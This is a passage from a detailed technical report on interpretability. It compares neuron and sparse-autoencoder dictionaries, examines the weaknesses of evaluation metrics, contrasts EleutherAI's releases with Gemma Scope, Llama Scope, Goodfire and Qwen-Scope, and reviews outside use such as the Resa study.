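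Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

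In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) studied what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the token "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

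### Do the neuron studies contradict Delphi's scores?

For the most part, the two sides measure different things:

| Study | Model | Question | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Does a one-prompt explanation pick out active passages? | 53% accuracy |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Does each sign of the neuron have one main job? | Yes for about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Does an agent's description pick out active passages? | 95% accuracy |
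| Shone and Dunlap | Includes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Does a neuron add two unrelated concepts at once? | In about 1% of cases or fewer |

The "John" neuron could fail Delphi's detection test, because it resembles the output latents that Delphi explains poorly, and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test. A neuron with a low detection score may therefore still have clear effects.

The 53% and 95% figures are harder to reconcile because both come from asking a language model to tell active passages from random text. Weak activations are an obvious possible explanation, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. But the top-32 rule in the Llama test was already stricter than a 3% cutoff, counting the average neuron as active on only 0.2% of tokens. The rule may still have selected the wrong neurons. If a few neurons have large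 values on almost every token, they would fill most of the 32 places, and other neurons would rarely count as active even when they mattered.

I'd expect the explainer to matter more than the threshold, but there is no direct evidence for this.

An agent can test a guess on new sentences and revise it, while Delphi's explainer sees 40 examples and answers once. The models differ too, and the Llama test may have mixed positive and negative activations. Running both kinds of explainer on the neurons and SAE latents of one Llama model would resolve most of this uncertainty.

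Readable neurons also don't make an MLP easy to read, because so many are active at once. Tigges and colleagues could delete the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts with a 2.9% rise in loss, leaving 7.8%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models, and most needed a larger share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. At 21.5%, an MLP as wide as Llama 3.1 8B's would need about 3,000 neurons per token, while a transcoder might use 32 to 128 latents.

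That comparison somewhat favors the transcoder, because the 2.9% limit covers deletions in every layer at once, while the increases of about 1% for EleutherAI's dictionaries come from replacing a single MLP. Using transcoders in every layer would cause a larger increase.

To trace a particular behaviour, a researcher needs only the neurons that affect it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they built a circuit-tracing pipeline on them. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

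The case for neurons applies mainly to dictionaries trained on MLPs. The residual stream has no neurons, and a model can benefit from compressing information there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, EleutherAI's residual-stream SAEs for Llama 3 8B still address a real problem, but the neurons are a strong alternative to its MLP SAEs and transcoders and need no further training.

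Early practical results for neurons are decent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. All this evidence comes from fairly recent models, so it may not carry over to Pythia, which is older and uses a different kind of MLP.

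### SAEs trained on random networks

A good test of an interpretability method is whether it gives a different result for a network that hasn't learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They based their training code on sparsify and their scoring on Delphi, and used Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and scorer.

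They trained residual-stream SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Pythia's weights before training | Pythia's embeddings before training |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

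The two randomized versions use new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the learned ones. The control destroys the link between a token and its vector, so its latents should be impossible to explain.

The SAEs had an expansion factor of 64 and $k = 32$, and were trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama. Delphi generated and scored explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. The random networks' fuzzing scores were far closer to the trained models' scores than to the control's, and at many layers the curves were hard to tell apart. Variance explained followed a broadly similar pattern.

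The result held up under several changes. Heap and colleagues repeated the test with a billion tokens on two of the models, with five random seeds on Pythia 70M, and with other expansion factors and values of $k$ on Pythia 160M. They also trained a deliberately crude SAE on Pythia 1B, with only twice as many latents as input dimensions and four active per token. It reconstructed activations much worse than the others, but its explanation scores were similar. However, scores fell sharply in the later layers of Pythia 1B when the SAE had trained on only a million tokens.

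### How a random network gets readable latents

A random network still receives real text. It gives the word "trainers" the same starting vector every time, and its layers scramble that vector in the same way, so an SAE can learn a direction for the result. One latent in layer 12 of the untrained Pythia 6.9B was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a randomized version, a latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark.

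The same argument works for any input made of a few active components. Let $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of components, $D$ holds their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an SAE may still recover it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments, random two-layer networks kept this sparse structure or even made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the preserved or the added structure matters more in Pythia.

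To separate simple latents from complex ones, they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers as latents became less tied to single words, while in the random networks it stayed low. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents were active on many different tokens without any pattern.

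Entropy and explanation scores are most informative together. In Pythia 6.9B, random networks had latents with low entropy and good scores, and the control had latents with high entropy and poor scores. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and good scores, which responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations. These latents are the best candidates for concepts the model learned.

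Paulo and colleagues tested an untrained SAE on a trained Gemma model, and its random directions scored near chance, while trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights scored well. The average explanation score therefore depends much more on whether the SAE was trained than on whether the language model was.

Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to attribute the problem to the metrics, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs miss what training adds to a model. This narrower conclusion fits the entropy results better. Other researchers have kept looking for suitable random baselines, for example in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

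Users of EleutherAI's Pythia dictionaries can run the same check, because Pythia's starting weights are public. They can use sparsify to train a matching SAE on those weights and compare the results. The released SAEs for the ordinary Pythia models cover MLP outputs and were trained for much longer than those in the residual-stream tests, so the size of the effect could differ.

### Training the same SAE twice

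To study random starting weights, Paulo and Belrose first trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order, for both.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. To compare the SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in the first with a different latent in the second so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine between two latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

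A small example with made-up similarities shows why the pairing has to consider all the latents together:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Taking the best single pair first would join A1 to B1 and leave A2 with B2, at only 0.50, for a total of 1.85. The Hungarian algorithm instead joins A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for a total of 2.22. A3 has no good partner in either matching.

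Paulo and Belrose ran the pairing once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. They called the rest "orphans". The two Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

The Llama SAEs had four times as many latents as the Pythia SAEs, so the lower figure for Llama doesn't prove that larger models give less stable latents. On Pythia alone, adding latents or raising $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the effect of training data and argues that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

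### Robust latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia MLP, for nine in total. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If each new run had an independent 58% chance of missing a given latent, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Some latents must therefore be much easier to find again than others. The number of unmatched latents fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that some would always remain.

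Latents found in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but some orphans had good explanations. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. By contrast, both SAEs had a latent for adverbs such as "often". These two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and scored 0.94 and 0.99.

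The 0.7 threshold can also make the two dictionaries look more different than they are. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for three related concepts, while the other has a separate latent for each, at right angles to one another. If the single latent points midway between the three, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The test would report no match even though both SAEs cover the same concepts. Paulo and Belrose accept this account and see an SAE as one useful way among many to divide up activation space.

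### What this means for a released dictionary

If one EleutherAI dictionary has no latent for, say, medical fraud, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another training run might have produced such a latent. Another run might also give different counts, so finding 40 latents about law and 20 about medicine doesn't show that the model has learned twice as much about law.

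A latent can be useful even if an SAE trained with a different seed lacks it. If turning it up makes the model write about reputation, that effect is real either way. Seed dependence is a bigger problem when comparing two models with one SAE each, because some of the differences could also appear between two SAEs for the same model.

The 30% figure may not apply exactly to the main Llama 3 8B releases, which cover the residual stream. In GPT-2 and the small model SmolLM, residual-stream latents overlapped less than MLP latents, but in Pythia they didn't. The direct solution is to train a second SAE at the same hookpoint and keep the latents that appear in both. The second SAE has to start from new random weights, because sparsify's `--finetune` option would start from the existing latents and inflate the overlap.

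For layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, comparing two existing SAEs gives a rough check of whether latents recur across training runs. EleutherAI's two releases each include a complete SAE with 131,072 latents for that layer. The SAEs were trained on different versions of RedPajama, so some latents could differ because of the text. If the two runs happened to use the same starting weights, the overlap would be too high. Even so, a latent in the first SAE with a close match in the second is a safer basis for a claim than one without a match.

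### Replacing latents with their explanations

The strictest test of an explanation is to replace the latent's activations with ones predicted from the explanation. Paulo and Belrose did this for a Pythia 160M skip transcoder in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, and false positives in the predictions removed almost all the benefit of the MLP.

The task is very hard because the transcoder is so sparse. Only 32 of its 32,768 latents are active on a token, so the predictions must be right for 99.9% of the inactive latents to produce no more than 32 false positives. At 99%, if the false positives had the same predicted strength as the truly active latents, only about three of the 32 places in the decoder would go to latents that were really active. The actual predictions were far less accurate than either rate.

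Delphi's ordinary tests can barely detect the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy on inactive passages. With 100 inactive passages per latent, 99% accuracy means one mistake per latent on average, and 99.9% means one for every ten latents. That difference would change the final score by less than half a percentage point. An explanation can therefore have an excellent detection score and still be far too imprecise to replace its latent.

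In the 2026 neuron work, Tigges and colleagues got a more encouraging result on an easier task. They simulated neurons from their descriptions, which reversed 73% of the reversible damage from deleting those neurons. They did this for strong activations, where descriptions are most accurate. Paulo and Belrose had to decide, for every token, which of 32,768 latents were active, so one bad explanation could displace latents that other explanations had predicted correctly.

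### Measuring interpretability without explanations

A latent can score poorly because it is bad or because its explanation is. The intruder test avoids the second problem because the evaluator picks the odd passage out without using an explanation. This could make comparisons between neurons and latents fairer, since the result wouldn't depend on how well one prompt works for explaining each kind of unit.

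The intruder test probably wouldn't solve the problem with random networks. A latent that is active only on "trainers" would pass even if the network had learned nothing, because the intruder would be easy to spot as the only one of the five passages without the marked word.

Token entropy also doesn't require an explanation of each latent, and it separates trained networks from random ones. But a latent with no pattern can have high entropy too, as the control showed. Combining entropy with the intruder test would help, because a latent that passes the test and is active on many different tokens must have some pattern beyond a single word. Matching latents across seeds shows whether a latent would appear again in another training run, which neither test measures.

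These measures don't produce labels, so they can't replace Delphi for someone who wants to search a dictionary for a concept. They are better suited to choosing which latents to explain. For a released Pythia SAE, a user could first compute entropy from stored activations, which requires no language model calls, and then run the explainer on latents that respond to more than one or two tokens.

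## How the design differs from other open releases

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Alibaba have also released dictionaries, and Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai released a set called Llama Scope. These groups made different choices from EleutherAI about where to train the dictionaries, which text to use and how much to publish about their quality.

OpenAI published its GPT-2 small SAEs in 2024 with the TopK recipe that EleutherAI adopted. The set comes in two widths, according to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also trained SAEs on GPT-4, but the public can only browse the latents of the largest one in a viewer.

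Google DeepMind made the largest release of 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. McDougall and colleagues extended the project to five sizes of Gemma 3 in December 2025.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four hookpoints and two widths. Goodfire released just two SAEs in January 2025, one for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

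The main new suite of 2026 is Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), released in May. It contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs across all groups.

| Release | Activation function | Hookpoints and layers | Latents | Training text and tokens | Published evaluations | Explanations | Training code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
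| EleutherAI, Llama and Pythia | TopK | Residual stream or MLPs; from two layers to all | 32,768 to 262,144 | The Pile or RedPajama, mostly about 8 billion | Almost none on the cards | For the 64x Llama 3.1 8B set | Yes | MIT for most |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 set, Gao and colleagues | TopK | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; all layers | 32,768 and 131,072 | OpenWebText | Loss, probes, token patterns, effects on output | Viewer with example texts | Yes | MIT |
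| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; all layers of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | Gemma pretraining text, 4–16 billion | Standard measures for every SAE | On Neuronpedia | Usage tutorial | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | JumpReLU | The same, plus transcoders; all layers of five sizes | 16,384 to about 1 million | Gemma 3 pretraining text, then chats | Loss, variance, frequency, explanation scores | On Neuronpedia | Usage tutorial | CC-BY-4.0 |
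| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders; all layers | 32,768 and 131,072 | SlimPajama | Loss and variance for all 256; ratings for a sample | On Neuronpedia | Yes | Public weights |
| Goodfire, Llama 8B and 70B | Probably ReLU with an L1 penalty | Residual stream; one layer per model | 65,536 for 70B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Active latents; steering tests without published scores | Through an API, now deprecated | Usage notebook | Meta's Llama licences |
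| *Qwen-Scope* | TopK | Residual stream; all layers of seven models | 32,768 to 131,072 | Qwen pretraining text, 0.5 billion | Tests of applications | Examples on Neuronpedia | None announced | Public weights |

Two of the entries are inferences. Goodfire didn't name the activation function for its open SAEs, but said it started from a 2024 Anthropic recipe that uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. The width of the 70B SAE is calculated from its file size, which Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* lists as 4.3 GB. At four bytes per weight, 8,192 weights per vector and two vectors per latent, a file of that size holds 65,536 latents.

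### A fixed or a varying number of active latents

TopK keeps the same number of latents on every token, while JumpReLU keeps each latent whose value exceeds its threshold, so the number can vary. Suppose four latents have the values 5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on one token, and 4, 3.5, 3 and 0.2 on another. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps the 0.4 on the first token but drops the 3 on the second. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 for every latent keeps one latent on the first token and three on the second, which is still an average of two.

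The drawback used to be that nobody could set the average directly. In the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues minimized

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. Unlike an L1 penalty, this term doesn't shrink the values of latents that stay active. But researchers still had to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial, and they needed an approximate gradient because a count changes in jumps. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the second term with one that has a target $L^\star$:

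$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,\big(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

With a target of 50 active latents, a token with 60 adds $4\lambda$ to the loss and a token with exactly 50 adds nothing. This gives JumpReLU much of the convenience of TopK.

A threshold also lets each latent activate independently of the others. Under TopK, a latent can be inactive because $k$ others were stronger, which makes it harder to claim that a concept was absent. He and colleagues therefore trained with TopK and then switched to a threshold that left 50 latents active on average. Among EleutherAI's dictionaries, the 64x SAEs are the best suited to the same switch.

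The average number of active latents can drift when the text changes. He et al. trained on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested on documents of 8,192. Near the end of the documents, the average had risen from 50 to 55 and the reconstruction error was 12% higher. A TopK dictionary would have kept 50 latents active, which makes sparsity predictable but might have made the error worse.

Latents that are active on a large share of tokens are a separate concern. Goodfire kept the older L1 method for its first Llama 3 SAE partly because TopK and JumpReLU seemed to produce such latents, according to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. McDougall and colleagues later found that adding a penalty on frequent latents to JumpReLU SAEs eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

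### Widths, seeds and neighbouring layers

EleutherAI usually offers one width at each hookpoint. The exceptions include the MLPs of layers 23 and 29 in Llama 3.1 8B, which have both a 32x and a 64x SAE. Those pairs don't isolate the effect of width, because EleutherAI used MultiTopK only for the wider ones.

Width affects which concepts get their own latent. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found a latent for Brexit in the SAE with 131,072 latents. The closest match in the smaller SAEs was a general latent for historical movements. Someone using only a smaller SAE could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent Brexit separately. Gemma Scope is better for studying this because it has seven widths, from 16,384 latents to about a million, at one layer of each of its two main models.

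For its two mixture-of-experts models, *Qwen-Scope* offers either 32,768 latents with $k = 50$ or 131,072 with $k = 100$. Because width and $k$ change together, a user who finds a difference between the two versions can't tell which one caused it.

Random starting weights also affect which latents an SAE learns. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs trained from different seeds at four layers of each Gemma 3 model, for one combination of width and sparsity. Users can therefore keep the latents that recur across seeds without training anything. EleutherAI's Llama and Pythia releases don't include sets of seeds for this purpose.

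The choice of hookpoints is more disputed. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream at every layer. Paulo and colleagues argued in their transcoder study that training SAEs on every residual-stream layer wastes computing power, because SAEs on nearby layers learn very similar latents, while those on nearby MLPs learn different ones. They recommended training transcoders on the MLPs instead. This is good advice for studying how a model computes something, but a residual-stream SAE is simpler for detecting or steering a concept at one depth.

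Alibaba's main evidence is practical. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the active latents, found a strong one for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. Such cases show that particular latents are useful, but they provide little evidence of how faithfully an SAE represents the whole activation. The training was also short, at 0.5 billion tokens according to Alibaba Cloud, about a seventeenth of what EleutherAI used for Llama 3.1 8B.

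### Web text or chat logs

EleutherAI trained its Llama SAEs on web text run through Meta's base models. Goodfire used the chat-tuned versions and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations between people and chatbots. It had also tried web text and found that the resulting latents were interesting but transferred less well to chat applications.

Goodfire suggests that the reason is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A chat model may store information about its upcoming response, such as the style, at those tokens. An SAE trained without them cannot learn the relevant latents.

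A mixture of chat and web text didn't solve the problem. It gave a wider variety of latents, but many more were dead or very rare, and the researchers thought the latents were worse for steering. They guess that a latent becomes readable before it becomes useful for changing the model's behaviour. With a more varied mixture of the same size, each latent gets less of the data it needs. The judgement about steering was an impression, not a measurement, so it isn't strong evidence against mixing.

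Tests by He and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They took 64 residual-stream SAEs trained on the base Llama 3.1 8B and ran them on the chat-tuned version with 4,000 real conversations. They found no significant drop in quality except at the final layer. At layer 15, substituting the wider SAE's output raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and only 0.090 in the chat model. They caution that chat may simply be easier to predict despite errors.

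Both findings can be true. Average loss counts every token equally, and turn markers are a small fraction of a conversation, so an SAE could fail to capture the activations at those tokens and still score well. EleutherAI's Llama 3.1 8B SAEs were also trained on the base model and web text, so they probably reconstruct ordinary chat text adequately, but they are riskier for finding latents that control tone or refusals.

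For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained each SAE on pretraining text and then fine-tuned a copy for the chat model. They took user prompts from public chat collections but had Gemma write the replies. Goodfire's training data dates from 2023, before Llama 3 existed, so its replies came from other models. Users could fine-tune EleutherAI's Llama SAEs for chat as Google DeepMind did, using sparsify's `--finetune` option.

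### Choosing a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that EleutherAI, Fudan and Goodfire all cover, and their three releases suit different work. EleutherAI published its SAEs for the model in summer 2024, before Fudan's Llama Scope in October and Goodfire's SAEs in January 2025.

Llama Scope is the obvious choice for following a concept through the model because it covers every layer, while EleutherAI covers only layers 23 and 29 and Goodfire only layer 19. He et al. also measured loss and variance for every Llama Scope dictionary on 50 million tokens. Llama Scope's training text includes code, books and scientific papers as well as web pages, so it may have better latents for those kinds of text than EleutherAI's SAEs, which were trained on a web corpus.

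Goodfire's SAE makes more sense for steering the chat model, but it comes with restrictions. Goodfire removed what it calls toxic features before release, according to *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, and asks safety researchers who want them to get in touch. A researcher who finds no latent for some harmful subject therefore can't tell whether the SAE failed to learn one or Goodfire deleted it. Goodfire provided the labels through its own software and announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API.

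EleutherAI's 64x set has 262,144 latents, the most of any open SAE of known width for this model. It also has an adjustable $k$ and published Delphi explanations. Its MIT licence puts fewer conditions on the weights than the Llama licence for Goodfire's SAE. The set is a good option for studying the later layers of the base model in detail, provided the user first checks the fit.

Using a single layer can limit steering as well as tracing. Goodfire found that some latents changed the model's behaviour reliably, while others that looked just as clear had almost no effect. Goodfire suggests that the model may build up some concepts over several layers, so that an SAE in the middle captures only part of the concept and later layers add the rest after the intervention. If so, this would affect EleutherAI's SAEs too.

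No published study seems to test any two of these three releases side by side. The Llama Scope paper compares its design with three other projects but leaves out EleutherAI's SAEs for the same model. The closest is EleutherAI's own Delphi study, which scored both its Llama SAEs and some from Gemma Scope. Because the two sets were trained on different language models, the scores can't show which developer trains better SAEs.

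Published figures from separate papers are an unreliable substitute. In Llama Scope, explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

Llama Scope's formula for reconstruction quality compares the squared error with the activation's squared distance from zero, whereas the usual formula uses its squared distance from the average activation. For the toy activation $(4, 1.5, 2)$ with an average of $(1, 1, 0)$, a squared error of 4.25 gives 68% on the usual formula and 81% on Llama Scope's. A Llama Scope figure can therefore look better than an EleutherAI figure for an equally good reconstruction.

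The hookpoint also matters. Gemma Scope found that residual-stream SAEs consistently harmed Gemma's predictions more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs did. Every later layer depends on the residual stream, so small errors there spread, while one MLP adds only a small part of the total. Llama Scope reports the opposite, that its residual-stream SAEs were generally better on all its measures, including loss. Gemma Scope's explanation is more convincing, but either way it would be a mistake to compare one developer's MLP SAE with another's residual-stream SAE.

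EleutherAI's 32x release and Llama Scope would be easy to compare fairly because both have SAEs with 131,072 latents for the MLP outputs of layers 23 and 29 in the same base model. Researchers could run both on a third body of text and measure the same variance, loss and Delphi scores. The main complication is sparsity, since EleutherAI used $k = 128$ at layer 29 and Llama Scope averages about 50 active latents. EleutherAI's 64x SAEs can run at $k = 50$, but they have twice as many latents.

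### Did anyone else adopt skip transcoders?

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, each in one version with a linear path and one without. Llama Scope and the first Gemma Scope, both released before EleutherAI's January 2025 paper, included transcoders without a linear path. Goodfire and Alibaba released only sparse autoencoders.

McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for the linear path. First, MLPs seem to be partly linear, so a separate path leaves the latents for the nonlinear part. Second, when a model spreads a concept over several layers, an MLP may only carry it forward, perhaps rotating it into a new direction. A linear map describes that step more faithfully than new latents would, and frees the latents to represent what the MLP adds.

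In their tests, the linear path left less variance unexplained at the same sparsity, for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls these paths "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit tracing. That is too strong as a general rule. Better reconstruction is almost guaranteed, because training can set an unhelpful path to zero, but results from circuit tracing are mixed.

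It isn't clear that the idea for Gemma Scope 2's linear skip connection came from EleutherAI. McDougall and colleagues use the same formula as EleutherAI, but they credit Dunefsky and colleagues and don't cite EleutherAI's paper. The transcoders in Dunefsky and colleagues' main experiments had no skip connection, so the credit may be for the observation that MLPs are partly linear. Gemma Scope 2 is good evidence that another strong team found the design worthwhile, but weaker evidence that EleutherAI influenced that team.

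### A small lab's releases and a uniform suite

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. EleutherAI's four 64x SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B would have taken roughly a hundredth as much computation as that project, assuming one pass through the text and no shortcuts.

Google DeepMind can offer so many versions partly because it stores activations on disk and reuses them. Its researchers estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than recomputing them once, so each additional width or sparsity level is fairly cheap. They say that computing activations during training, as EleutherAI does, is better when disk space is limited or the settings are known in advance.

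A uniform suite is most useful for comparing layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained all SAEs of a given width on the same number of tokens, so a difference between layers is unlikely to come from one run stopping early. EleutherAI's partly finished second release for Llama 3 8B lacks this consistency. Published measurements for each SAE also save users from repeating the same checks.

Other people can repeat and change EleutherAI's work because its code and training text are public. The text behind Gemma Scope and *Qwen-Scope* is private, so outsiders can't retrain those SAEs on the original data to check whether a surprising latent appears again. Llama Scope also has public code and text, which makes it nearly as open as EleutherAI's Llama releases, and it is much better evaluated. But none of the other releases covers a language model as open as Pythia, which lets researchers study how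 latents relate to what was in the model's training data and when the model learned it.

Company support can also end. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said it had made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and Goodfire has deprecated the software that served its labels. Downloaded weights keep working, but an open library is most useful when a user needs a dictionary for a newer model and may have to train it themselves.

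The biggest weakness of EleutherAI's release is that most of its cards lack variance and loss figures. EleutherAI could produce these without matching other groups' resources, by evaluating each released file much as He and colleagues evaluated each dictionary. They used 50 million tokens per dictionary, only 0.6% of the 8.5 billion that EleutherAI used to train its Llama 3.1 8B SAEs.

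## Which outside studies used the dictionaries and tools

More outside studies have used Delphi than have used EleutherAI's dictionaries or training code. The numbers are small, and few of the studies depend on how good the dictionaries are.

A study counts only if its text, code or settings name the weights, the library (sparsify or its old name, sae) or the pipeline. The tally comes from full-text arXiv searches for those names in December 2026, title searches for suspected users, and one web search. The search was incomplete, so the counts are minimums. Citation counts would be misleading because people often cite the Delphi paper for its method and then write their own code. The August 2025 circuit-tracing comparison doesn't count as outside use because EleutherAI researchers took part.

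### Resa: passing on reasoning ability with an SAE

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used EleutherAI's SAE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill for short) to try to pass reasoning ability from one model to another. The target was R1-Distill itself. The source was usually Tina, a version of R1-Distill that had gone through further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The procedure has four steps:

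1. The source model reads problems with their final answers but no worked reasoning. The answer appears between the two markers that normally enclose the model's reasoning.
2. An SAE trains on the output of one MLP near the middle of the source model. By default, the researchers start from EleutherAI's SAE and fine-tune it.
3. They freeze the SAE and insert it at the same place in the target model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the real activations.
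4. They train low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the target's existing weights) until the target works well with the SAE in place. Then they remove the SAE and keep the adapters.

The training objective in the last step is

$$\min_{\Theta}\; D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{y}, y)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the adapters, $\tilde{y}$ for the target's predictions with the SAE inserted, and $y$ for its predictions without it. Nothing in this formula directly rewards correct answers. Wang and colleagues think it works because the SAE has learned the source's reasoning features, and the target has to develop compatible ones.

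They tested the models on six sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives average scores for models trained on a dataset called STILL:

| Model | SAE | Source model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original R1-Distill | None | None | 41.18% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers | None | None | 39.00% |
| Resa | EleutherAI's, as released | None | 44.99% |
| Resa | EleutherAI's, fine-tuned | Tina | 47.28% |
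| Resa | New | Tina | 47.36% |
| Resa | EleutherAI's, fine-tuned | R1-Distill | 44.73% |
| Resa | New | R1-Distill | 48.06% |
| Tina | None | None | 48.16% |

The best of these Resa models nearly matched Tina, and training one cost about $1. An SAE trained from scratch did as well as a fine-tuned one, and both did better than EleutherAI's released SAE. Wang and colleagues conclude that the SAE needs to be trained on the reasoning problems, and that its earlier training on general text matters less.

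The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks from the averages. Two of the six tests are AIME mathematics contests with 30 questions each, and the model with the fine-tuned SAE answered three more questions correctly on each contest than the one with the released SAE. Those six questions account for more than the 2.3-point gap, and the released SAE did better on the three tests that aren't mathematics contests (MATH500, GPQA Diamond and Minerva). Each figure also comes from the best of several checkpoints. However, all four checkpoints with the fine-tuned SAE scored higher than all four with the released one, which suggests the difference is real.

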